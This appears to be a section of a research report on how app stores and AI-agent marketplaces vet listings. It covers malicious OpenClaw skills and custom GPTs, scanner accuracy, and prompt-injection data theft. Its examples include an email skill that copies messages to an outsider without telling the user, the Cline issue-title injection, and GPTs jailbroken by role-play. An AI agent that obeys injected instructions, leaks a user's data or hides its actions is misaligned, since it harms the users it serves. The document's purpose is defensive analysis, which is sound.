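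In December 2025 the security company Koi described a longer-running case, involving a group it called ShadyPanda. Five extensions had operated normally for years, some since 2018 or 2019, and had collected about 300,000 users. In mid-2024 an update turned them into backdoors that checked every hour for new instructions. The good reviews and store badges they had earned while harmless then helped the harmful versions look safe. A long clean record is some evidence that a creator is honest, but a dishonest creator can build one in order to exploit it later, and has more reason to do so if the store relaxes its checks on established listings.

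Some apps get past review without ever changing, by hiding their bad behavior from reviewers. In September 2025 the ad-fraud company HUMAN reported on 224 Google Play apps in a scheme it named SlopAds. The apps committed ad fraud only on the phones of people who had arrived through the operators' own advertisements, and behaved normally for people who found them in the store directly. A reviewer who installed one from the store would have seen nothing wrong. Google removed the apps HUMAN had identified, but by then they had been downloaded 38 million times.

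A store can respond by making its tests look more like ordinary use, with varied devices, locations and histories. This costs money, and the developer only needs to find one difference between the tests and ordinary use.

In other cases, the harmful part lies outside what the store reviews. CamScanner, a popular document-scanning app, carried malware called Necro while it was on Google Play. Its developers said they had not intended this and blamed an advertising component from another company. Necro is a dropper, meaning it mainly installs other programs on the phone, so a review of the app alone would not include everything the app could later install. Kotzias and colleagues found Necro on 680,000 devices, more than any other malware or nuisance family in their data.

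Poor vetting by middlemen creates a similar gap. Kotzias and colleagues ranked the signing keys behind unwanted apps by the number of devices they reached, and three of the top ten belonged to services that build apps from templates for people who can't program. Between 20 and 60 percent of the app files those services signed were unwanted. The researchers suspect that the services did little to vet the apps customers paid them to publish. An agent-building tool that drafts a listing from a typed description also serves people who can't program, and it makes publishing even easier.

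### Alexa skills, where most of the program is out of sight

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has had a marketplace like this for a decade. Outside developers publish voice applications called skills, which have little in common with the instruction packages of the same name that OpenClaw users install. A person says the name of an Alexa skill and talks to it. The code that decides what to answer runs on a remote server or in cloud storage that the developer controls, and Alexa speaks the reply. In this respect an Alexa skill is closer to a Poe server bot, or to a ChatGPT plugin with its own MCP server, than any phone app is.

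Amazon checks Alexa skills when developers submit them. To test this check, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 234 skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules, and Amazon certified every one (*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, 2020). This is better evidence than any count of refusals, because the researchers knew how many bad submissions there were. However, the test only shows how Amazon handled rule-breaking skills at the time, and a reviewer may be more alert to theft than to a skill that asks a forbidden kind of question.

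For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries and submitted skills of their own. They could publish under any company's name, so the developer's name on a listing did not guarantee who had made it. They could also change the code on their server after approval so that a skill asked users for information it had not requested during review. About 23 percent of the skills that used Alexa's permission system to get sensitive data had privacy policies that did not fully disclose what the skills collected.

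The same researchers looked for skill squatting, in which a developer gives a skill a name that sounds like a popular skill's name, so that a misheard request opens the wrong one. They found no substantial abuse of it. Weak vetting leads to widespread attacks only when attackers also have something worth stealing and a way to profit from it, and most Alexa skills offered little of either. An agent that reads a family's email and bank statements offers much more of both.

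McClaran, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?*, studied how many Alexa skills use dynamic content, meaning anything that can alter a skill's answers without a change to its code or a new submission to Amazon. They gathered listings for 59,695 skills and chose the most-reviewed ones in each category, leaving 10,407. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then talked to these skills through Amazon's test simulator, answering their questions and trying different conversation branches.

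Of the 10,407 skills, 3,572, or 34 percent, had dynamic content in their conversations. This share is a rough measure of how much of the store Amazon could approve without knowing what users would later hear. It does not measure bad behavior, since some skills, such as weather skills, need dynamic content. The share may be higher among working skills, because the total includes 3,195 that did not start properly.

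Researchers found 797 Alexa skills, about 8 percent, whose dynamic content was offensive, possibly unsuitable for children, or requested personal information. Several skills in the children's categories asked for a name or birthday they did not need. One skill kept track of users' credit cards, including the numbers, and used cloud storage that anyone could access without Amazon's approval. The researchers found no card numbers in that storage.

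About 10 percent of the skills used one of three storage areas where anyone could upload or delete files. Even if the owner of such a skill was honest, a stranger could replace a recording so that Alexa asked the user for an address. McClaran and colleagues did this successfully with a skill of their own. They also built a skill that read out headlines from a blog. When they changed the blog, the skill read out the new text without another check by Amazon.

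The problem counts are less certain than the technical findings. The researchers detected dynamic content and personal requests mostly by matching keywords. The detector for personal requests did badly in its first test because postal codes triggered it, although its precision was 80 percent in a later sample of 50 flagged conversations. A second tool, made by Microsoft, flagged many more conversations and would have raised the problem total to 49 percent of skills. The researchers reported that result separately because they could not confirm its accuracy. The simulator also sometimes jumped from one skill to another, so a few answers may have come from the wrong skill.

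Developers must put any request for information from a user's Alexa account in the part of a skill that Amazon certifies, so they can't add one later by changing the server. But the skill can still ask the user for the information aloud. ChatGPT plugins have the same gap, even though OpenAI locks their tool descriptions.

McClaran and colleagues also found that warnings about dynamic content were of little use. Most skills carry one whether or not their content changes, and people who open a skill by voice never hear it.

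### Identity checks for every Android developer

Google is extending one step of store review, the identity check, to apps distributed outside its store. A developer must verify an identity with Google and register each app, or people with certified Android devices, which ship with Google's own apps and services, won't be able to install it the normal way. The rules took effect on September 30, 2026, for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

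Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout of developer verification starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi. Google will extend it to every source of apps over the following months. Developers have registered millions of apps since March, and Google says these account for over 99 percent of Android installs.

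Open-source developers have fought Google's developer registration plan since the company announced it in August 2025. The most prominent critic is F-Droid, a nonprofit store for free and open-source apps only. Ticong (2025), in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, quotes its warning that the rule would create a "choke point." Registration ties each Android app's unique identifier to a particular developer. F-Droid says it cannot force volunteers to register with Google, and it does not want to register their apps itself because that would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights." It predicted that the rule would end the project in its current form.

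Critics also doubt that the rule will improve security much. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project points out that researchers keep finding malware in Google's own store, where developers already have to identify themselves, and that Play Protect can already deal with bad apps on the device. The campaign group Keep Android Open objects to the fee, the government identification and Google's power to decide whose software people may run.

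Google maintains that developers will still be able to use any store or distribute apps directly, according to Android Authority (2025). It has also made exceptions for students and hobbyists, who can now open a limited account without a fee or a government ID and share apps with up to 50 devices, raised from 20. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps after steps that include confirming that nobody is pressuring them, restarting the device and waiting 24 hours, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). The wait is meant to stop phone scammers, who need victims to act before they have time to think.

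The exceptions answer the strongest complaint, that Google would block unregistered software altogether. They help F-Droid less, since its apps may be a tiny part of the 1 percent of installs that remain unregistered. A newcomer who wants one small open-source app may give up during the 24-hour wait. F-Droid is still operating, and Mehta (2026) reports in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that it announced a rewritten version 2.0 in September. The rule does not yet affect F-Droid in most countries, so F-Droid's prediction remains untested.

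Evidence from before the rule gives Google some support. Kotzias and colleagues found unwanted apps hidden among others signed with publicly known test keys, which anybody can use. Apps signed with such keys were on 1.83 million devices, though Google Play does not accept them. Registration would make it harder to hide apps this way. The researchers also found that 86 percent of signing keys had signed no unwanted files and 13 percent had signed only unwanted files, which suggests that a developer's record is a good guide to the developer's next app. Keys that had signed only one file explain part of this pattern, though, because they must fall into one of those two groups.

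An identity check makes a ban harder to evade and gives the police someone to look for. It is little help in predicting whether an app will change later, and the developers of Apple's 59,000 removed apps had all been through enrollment. It helps even less when an app changes hands. To catch a case like The Great Suspender's, a store would have to learn of the sale, check the buyer and review the next update as though it were a new product.

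## Whether review can recognize a harmful agent

Phone app reviewers examine code that does the same thing whenever it runs under the same conditions. Much of an agent, however, is ordinary English that a model interprets in each new conversation. A harmful agent can therefore pass review even though its creator has hidden nothing, because the reviewer read the instructions but did not foresee how the model would act on them.

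Researchers have counted harmful listings among custom GPTs and skills and tested the scanners meant to find them. There seem to be no comparable figures for OpenAI's plugin directory or Poe's bots, so the evidence applies to them only as far as they resemble the marketplaces studied.

### Why an agent is harder to review than an app

The harmful part of an agent is often a few lines of text. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labeled 632 flaws, such as a step that collects passwords, in 157 malicious skills. They found 84 percent of the flaws in the skills' instruction files, which mix prose with commands for the agent to run, and less than 9 percent in separate program code. A scanner built to inspect program code would therefore find few of these flaws.

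Whether a line is harmful also depends on what the agent is for. Suppose the household-budget helper is instructed to send each monthly summary to the address in its settings. The same instruction is a useful feature if the address belongs to the family's accountant and theft if it belongs to the creator. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the root of the problem. Honest skills also install software, run commands and ask for access tokens, so a checker has to judge whether the advertised task justifies each request.

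The usual defenses against prompt injection separate the user's instructions from outside material and try to stop the agent from obeying that material. They are little help against malicious skills, because a skill consists of an outsider's instructions, which the agent is supposed to obey. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that a harmful command in a skill sits among many legitimate ones and has the same authority.

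Skills do not have to state what they need, either. ChatGPT's original plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, each came with a list of the operations it could perform, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. They have little in common with ChatGPT's current plugins. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, no other widely used kind of add-on has had a list that limits it in this way. Without one, a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a skill requests more than it needs.

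An agent's behavior also changes with the conversation. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity GPT that refused to help build monitoring software when the request made clear that the target had not consented, but gave technical help when the request did not mention consent. A reviewer who tried only one of these requests would have recorded either a well-behaved GPT or a violation, depending on the wording.

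Finally, the platform can replace the model underneath an agent after approving it. The creator has changed nothing, but the reviewer tested a different system from the one now running. In Rodriguez's data, which give a rough idea of how much this matters, GPT-4 passed 326 of 688 sets of test prompts and GPT-4o passed 324. The difference is tiny, but these models are closely related, and less similar models might differ more.

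### What plain language and AI testing offer reviewers

The same features help reviewers in some ways. The instructions are in English, and some malicious ones are blunt enough to recognize without expertise. One email skill that Liu and colleagues found directed the agent to copy every message to an outside address and not to tell the user.

Comparing a skill's description with its behavior also helps reviewers identify malicious skills, because honest creators rarely have a reason to conceal what a skill does. Liu and colleagues found that 73 percent of the malicious skills they confirmed had abilities that nobody could have inferred from the public description.

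AI makes this kind of checking cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 testing 782 custom GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. Paying a person to spend five minutes on each would have cost about $1.25 per GPT at British wages. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills for an estimated $34. Their method uses a small model to pick out the five passages in each skill that draw most of its attention as instructions, and sends only those to a stronger model to judge. At these prices, a platform could afford to retest every listing whenever it changed the model.

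A platform that hosts agents can also see far more than outside researchers can. Shen, Shen and colleagues studied the GPT Store in *GPTRACKER* without access to the instructions creators had written. OpenAI also limited each of their accounts to 40 prompts every three hours, and at that rate sending one prompt to every GPT would have taken four to six years. Neither restriction applies to OpenAI. Shen and colleagues suggest that platforms put the same forbidden questions to a suspect GPT and its underlying model, since a GPT that behaves worse than that model may have been built for misuse.

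These advantages shrink once part of an agent runs outside the platform's servers. Poe cannot read a server bot's code, and OpenClaw cannot watch every skill on its users' machines. Even on its own servers, a platform can monitor agents closely only by examining what users say to them, which many users would not want.

### What the directories check today

Platforms could vet listings much more thoroughly than their published checks do. Of the directories described earlier, only OpenAI's requires operator approval for each listing. The official MCP Registry verifies who published a server but not what the server does. ClawHub opened with little more than a minimum account age and user reports, but now relies mainly on software. It added VirusTotal and ClawScan scans after the malware campaigns of early 2026, and announced in June that NVIDIA would also help screen its skills.

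Anthropic created the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. It advises users to install skills only from trusted sources, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, but leaves them to decide which sources to trust. Many people find skills through websites that index public code repositories. Liu and colleagues found that the two largest in January 2026, skills.rest and SkillsMP, did no central vetting.

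### How much misuse researchers found in the GPT Store

Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's review of custom GPTs by searching the GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. They found 755,297 GPTs and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, score each one's name, description and sample opening prompts against OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then read the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed.

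The study found 2,051 misused GPTs, or 0.27 percent of those it examined. The largest groups involved illegal activity, fraud and economic harm such as gambling. The most used one, with about 300,000 conversations, disguised machine-written text to evade detectors.

All of these GPTs advertised their purpose, so OpenAI's reviewers could have noticed it without talking to them. Some did not do what they advertised. When the researchers clicked the GPTs' own sample prompts, GPTs without extra tools answered 77 percent of the prompts in the illegal-activity group but only 46 percent in the hate-speech group. The model's refusals prevented some of the harm that review had let through.

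This count would miss GPTs that conceal their purpose. To find some of these, Shen and colleagues checked the websites linked from creators' profiles. They found 446 GPTs from 50 creators whose profiles linked to sites that security companies considered malicious. One creator had 80 such GPTs, with names suggesting a coding assistant or a logo designer, and people had used them about 139,000 times. The study could not detect a GPT that had a harmless description and no suspicious link.

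Rodriguez and colleagues found a very different failure rate, 58.7 percent. They searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend," "hacking" and "homework," sent five direct requests to each of 782 GPTs, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. One bad reply was enough to fail a GPT. The failure rate was 98 percent for GPTs found with the romantic search words, about two-thirds for the academic ones and 7 percent for the cybersecurity ones.

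This failure rate covers only GPTs in three areas where the researchers expected trouble. The headline of an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), might lead readers to assume that the rate covers the whole store.

The comparison with ordinary ChatGPT is more useful to a reviewer. Given the same prompts, plain GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPT in 93 percent of cases. Many of the academic GPTs failed because they would write a whole essay on request, and ChatGPT would do that too. In 34 of the 688 repeated cases, about 5 percent, the custom GPT failed where GPT-4 passed, and in 14 the reverse happened. OpenAI could start with the 34 to find creators who had made things worse. The other failures are a problem with the model, or with a rule that the model itself does not follow.

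People do not always agree on what counts as a violation. Three of the researchers independently labeled a sample of replies. They agreed well on replies to direct requests, but little better than chance on replies to requests framed as fiction or role-play, so the main study left those requests out.

OpenAI responded unevenly to reports. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on September 11, 2024, and two weeks later 1,316 of them were gone. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote to OpenAI and were told five days later to report each GPT through a public form, which they found impractical with hundreds to report. After another two weeks, seven of the GPTs had disappeared. Perhaps OpenAI acted faster on GPTs that announced a forbidden purpose. Five of the creators that Shen and colleagues tracked put up new misused GPTs after OpenAI took down their old ones.

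### ClawHavoc and the counts of malicious skills

ClawHub had almost no review early on, and attackers used it to distribute malware. In February 2026 the security company Koi documented 341 malicious skills in a campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as useful tools but would not work until the user or agent installed a "prerequisite" that was malware. Another security company, Antiy, counted 1,184 malicious skills in a campaign that month. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

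Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86 percent used the fake-prerequisite trick. Two accounts had published 81 percent of them. Even a simple check for near-identical listings from the same account would have exposed much of the campaign.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of ClawHub by the security company Snyk, made when the trouble there was at its worst. Snyk's software found at least one issue it rated critical in 534 of 3,984 skills. The researchers checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, but did not have time to check them all. Eight of the 76 were still available when the paper was published, including some that matched a pattern other researchers had already reported.

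Liu and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate malicious skills from merely suspicious ones. They collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026 and used search rules and an AI model to look for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and watched what it did for up to a minute at a time. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined their logs and code and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single publisher had made 85 of the 157. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, and they had 26 lines of text in common.

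The two sites removed or stopped listing all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, which supports the finding that they were malicious. By then, the skills had been available for up to three months. The researchers consider 157 a lower bound. Of the 413 unconfirmed candidates they examined, about 2 percent were attacks the test had missed. Another 93 percent contained behavior that waits for a trigger and had not run during the test. If all such skills were malicious, the true number would be in the thousands, but waiting for a trigger does not prove bad intent.

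The largest count comes from the security company ESET. It analyzed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and rated about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

ClawHub's new scanners did not keep out every malicious skill. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two stole information from Macs using the same kind of fake prerequisite as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's audit had passed one of these and given no verdict on the other. The creator of a third skill had exploited a limit on what scanners will process. The security company JFrog had publicly identified that skill as malicious in March, but ClawHub still offered it for download in mid-May.

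The remaining two contained no conventional malware for a scanner to match. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers and steered users toward products that paid its operator a commission. The operator could change the list at any time. The other had users' agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, in a scheme to profit from a new token's launch. A reviewer would have to understand the business behind these skills to object to them. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

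In June 2026, testers also got sample skills past the scanners of several marketplaces.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Published rates of malicious skills range from about 0.1 percent to 17 percent, mostly because the researchers sampled different places and set different standards of proof.

| Study | Sample | Confirmed or rated malicious | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills in three marketplaces | 0.10% | 0.27% flagged |
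| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two indexing sites | 0.16% | 4.4% matched a suspicious pattern |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 skills | 0.3% | 2.8% suspicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills on ClawHub | 1.9% | 13.4% had a critical issue |
| Bitdefender, reported by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | About 17% | Not given |

Even within a single study, the figure depends on the standard of proof. Snyk's looser figure is seven times its strict one, and Liu and colleagues' is 27 times theirs. A skill that handles passwords carelessly may deserve a warning, but carelessness doesn't make its creator a thief.

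The sample matters because a single campaign makes up a much larger share of a small registry. If Koi's 341 skills had all been among the 3,984 that Snyk examined, they would have made up almost 9 percent. Etteib and colleagues later examined ClawHub when it had 30,228 skills and confirmed 48 as malicious, or 0.16 percent. Growth, removals and the new scanners may all have contributed to the fall. But the study's method was deliberately cautious, and it looked for harmful instructions while largely ignoring program code. In a laboratory test it found only 11 of 21 planted attacks, with no false alarms.

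A few malicious skills per thousand is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large, open collection, though probably a low one. It is a poor guide to how many people are harmed. Kotzias and colleagues could measure the share of app installs that were unwanted, whereas these studies count listings, most of which may have hardly any users. One campaign in July 2026, however, reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Download counts are not a reliable measure of harm either, because creators can inflate them.

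### How well scanners do

Guo and colleagues built a test to compare scanners on the same material. It has 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 came from real attackers and a few from the test files of existing scanners. An AI model wrote the other 3,214 to cover types of attack that real attackers have seldom tried, and the researchers kept only those whose harmful behavior showed up when an agent used them. For honest skills they took the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub. These are five of the twelve scanner setups they tried:

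| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and AI | 98% | 23% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, AI mode | Rules and AI | 93% | 37% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | AI | 87% | 16% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 29% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 22% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use AI catch most attacks because they can read instructions and code together. They also flag many legitimate skills, because these too may need to install software or request a password, which is what makes review difficult. Scanners that look for known signs of malware rarely flag legitimate skills, but they miss attacks that leave no such sign.

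VirusTotal looks much better on real, published attacks, catching 88 percent of 703. Nearly all of the 703 delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognizing. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords and other credentials directly. A platform that relied on it would be fairly well protected against last winter's campaign but poorly protected against creators who had changed their methods. Its low false alarm rate also makes it look more accurate than it is, because the honest skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

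Most scanners had more trouble detecting attacks written purely as instructions. Tencent's tool caught 99 percent of attacks in program code but 75 percent of those written as instructions. Of the skills designed to slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, Tencent's tool caught 36 percent and Cisco's 32 percent. Sentry's tool caught more than 91 percent of every kind of harmful skill, but it also flagged nearly one in four harmless ones.

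A company's own tests can give very different results from other tests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that Snyk's critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 percent of their confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another site. In the test by Guo and colleagues, a Snyk scanner caught 29 percent. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, and Snyk had drawn its malicious examples from skills that its own scanner had flagged.

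### What a good scanner would do in a large marketplace

A scanner that is right most of the time will still raise mostly false alarms when harmful listings are rare. The illustration below takes its totals from ESET's count and assumes an accuracy rate for the scanner.

Suppose a marketplace has 900,000 skills, of which 3,000 are malicious. A scanner catches 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the benign ones.

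- It finds 2,850 malicious skills (95 percent of 3,000) and misses 150.
- It wrongly flags 17,940 honest skills (2 percent of 897,000).
- It flags 20,790 skills in all, and 2,850 ÷ 20,790 gives a precision of about 14 percent.

Six of every seven flagged skills would therefore come from honest creators. If the platform blocked everything the scanner flagged, it would block nearly 18,000 legitimate skills to stop fewer than 3,000 malicious ones.

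None of the five scanners in the table matches this hypothetical scanner. With Sentry's measured rates, the same marketplace would flag about 210,000 honest skills and catch about 2,950 malicious ones, for a precision of 1.4 percent. With VirusTotal's rates, precision would be about 42 percent, but some 2,350 malicious skills would stay listed.

People would have to sort the 20,790 flags, which at five minutes each would take about 1,730 hours, close to a year's work for one person. That would cost about $26,000 at the wage Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, which any large company could afford. But while five minutes may be enough to see that a chatbot is posing as a girlfriend, it may not be enough to work out what a skill's code does. If each flag took an hour, the job would take twelve people a year and cost about $1.2 million, assuming $60 an hour for someone with security training.

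The scanner would still have saved a lot of work, since checking all 900,000 skills for five minutes each would take 75,000 hours. The backlog also needs clearing only once. Guo and colleagues cite more than 500 new skills a day on major platforms. At the assumed accuracy, 500 submissions would yield about a dozen flags, which two reviewers could handle even if each flag took an hour. Updates would add to this work because they need checking too.

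Requiring two scanners to agree would improve precision. If a second scanner were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 2,710 malicious and 360 honest skills would remain flagged, a precision of 88 percent. But together they would miss about 290 malicious skills, compared with 150 for one scanner. Real scanners are not independent, but there is some evidence that requiring agreement helps. When Etteib and colleagues ran the same AI judge on both selected passages and the full text of each skill, only 3 of the 133 skills flagged both times proved to be false alarms. Flagging a skill when either scanner flags it has the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues combined pairs of tools this way and caught nearly every malicious skill, but the pairs that caught the most also flagged most of the honest ones.

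These calculations depend on reviewers being able to tell whether a flagged skill is malicious. Two researchers from the study by Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious, 27 were false alarms and 80 were security tools that could be used legitimately or maliciously. They could not settle the other 121. If reviewers had the same trouble with the 20,790 flags, about 7,000 would end in dispute, and the platform would need a rule for them. OpenClaw's practice of leaving suspicious skills up with a warning favors honest creators whose work looks odd, but it leaves the decision to users, who have less information than the reviewers did.

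## How an approved agent can leak data, and what limits the damage

Suppose a marketplace approves an agent that reads a person's email each morning and writes a short summary. The agent could leak the person's email even if its summaries are good and the reviewer did everything right. Which safeguard would help depends on who caused the leak.

### Three ways an email summarizer can leak

A dishonest creator can build the leak into the agent. An agent that summarizes email can also send the creator a copy of the mail, as at least one malicious email skill did before researchers reported it.

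An agent from an honest creator can also leak data if it follows malicious instructions in a message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The sender can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

An honest creator can also lose control of an update or depend on a supplier who does. AgentWiki describes how this happened to Cline, an AI coding tool. An attacker put instructions in the title of an issue, a public report that anyone can file on GitHub, and an AI bot that sorted Cline's issues followed the instructions. The attacker then stole the credentials for publishing Cline and released a malicious version to users who had reason to trust its developer.

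Some skills refer agents to an outside source, such as a web page, for instructions. Anyone who gains control of that source can change what the agent does without changing the skill that the marketplace approved. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822, or about one in eight, referred agents to untrusted outside sources for instructions. Those skills had 6.7 million installations.

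The user loses the same mail in all three cases, but banning the creator solves the problem only in the first.

### Why a leak needs three things at once

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is exposed to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. If any one of these is missing, an attacker's message can no longer get the data out.

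The second condition matters because a language model receives the user's request, the creator's instructions and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Older injection attacks exploit programs that fail to keep commands separate from data. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, skills have no defined separation between the two.

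An inbox meets two of the three conditions, since it is full of private information and anyone can write to it. The designer of an inbox summarizer can therefore remove only the third, the agent's means of sending data out. This takes more than withholding a "send" button because, as Willison points out, an agent can also pass information to an outsider by loading an image from a web address or by offering the user a link to click.

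The three conditions apply to attacks by outsiders. A dishonest creator needs only two of them, access to private data and a way to send it out, because the agent already contains the hostile instructions.

Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by combining harmless skills. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a test of an agent with one skill that read an Outlook inbox and another that sent email to any address. The user asked the agent to check the mail and deal with anything that needed attention. The inbox contained a phishing email and a message from the company's finance chief. The agent took the request as general permission to act and sent data to the attacker. A reviewer who examined either skill alone would have had no reason to reject it.

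Researchers at Meta have turned the three conditions into a rule, the "Agents Rule of Two." According to AgentWiki, an agent may meet at most two of them in a session, and one that needs all three must not operate autonomously. The rule is easy to check, but it prevents many of the agents people most want, such as one that answers their email, from working unsupervised.

### Outside connections pass data on in normal use

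A custom GPT can leak data without an attack, because in normal use it may pass parts of a conversation to an outside service. The builder describes to the model which requests the service accepts and what information each must contain, and the model fills in the requests from what the user has said.

If the email summarizer were connected to an appointment-booking service, a user might ask it to book the Thursday slot that a clinic had offered by email. The service needs only a date and a time, but if its request form also has a description field, the model may write "discuss biopsy results" there because that is the appointment's purpose. The booking company would then hold a medical fact about the user, even though every part of the system had worked as intended.

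The same thing can happen with a ChatGPT plugin that uses its creator's own MCP server. OpenAI required GPT builders with outside connections to declare a privacy policy before publishing, but a policy describes how the service uses information and does not reduce how much it receives. Reviewers can help limit that amount because the creator has to state what each request contains. For example, they should reject a booking tool that asks for the full text of an email.

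### Weaknesses that honest creators leave

Many creators make leaks more likely without meaning to. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025. They removed duplicates, deleted skills, very short ones and ones not in English, which left 31,132. Automated scanners picked out suspicious skills, and a language model then judged each one, finding at least one of 14 kinds of weakness in 26.1 percent of the 31,132.

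About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8 percent of all skills, had only low-severity faults. A typical one was loading outside code packages without locking them to a specific version, so a tampered new release would run automatically. Another 8.1 percent had faults that could be careless or deliberate, such as sending data to a fixed outside address. The remaining 5.2 percent had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

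That last label seems too strong. When the researchers read the 87 most alarming skills themselves, they found clear signs of bad intent in 23. A later study confirmed only 0.16 percent of the skills on the same two sites as malicious. The 5.2 percent is better understood as the share of skills with dangerous features, whatever their creators intended.

Of the skills scanned, 13.3 percent contained code or instructions that could expose private information. The scanner was fairly accurate. In a check against 200 hand-labeled skills, 86.7 percent of those it flagged had a weakness, and it found 82.5 percent of the skills that had one. A further test ran 25 of the skills flagged with the highest confidence and confirmed exploitable behavior in 72 percent of them.

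Skills that included program code had weaknesses more often (40.6 percent) than those with only instructions (24.2 percent). Recent maintenance made no measurable difference, so picking the most recently updated email skill adds little safety. *SkillSecurer* (2026) exploited five real skills in live tests. Its researchers are withholding the details until they finish notifying the skills' maintainers.

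*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 14,904 custom GPTs with seven kinds of manipulative request, and concludes that over 95 percent lacked adequate protection. Role-play requests got past the rules of 96.5 percent, 91 percent would produce phishing content, and about 31 percent failed every test.

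In these tests the user is the attacker, so most of the failures endanger other people rather than the user's own data. About 92 percent of the GPTs revealed their hidden instructions, which mainly harms builders, particularly any who put a password or a client's details there. OpenAI's own models failed some of the same tests, so builders are not solely to blame. The study suggests that an instruction such as "never share the user's mail" is weak protection, because people can easily get these GPTs to ignore their instructions.

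### How often models obey hostile text

Hostile messages would stop being a problem if models reliably ignored instructions in the mail they summarize, and the leading models have come much closer to this in the past year. In August 2025, Willison noted that hidden instructions worked on Anthropic's browser agent in 23.6 percent of tests when it ran without added protections. In September 2026, with its strongest safeguards on, Claude Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios.

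The security firm Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It built a benchmark from attacks that worked on many models, so companies can be compared on the same test. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
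| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Anthropic tested its models without their protections against injection, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figure for a version of Astra with safeguards on. The two companies also used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. Most of the other leading models in Anthropic's comparison failed between 24 and 53 percent of the time.

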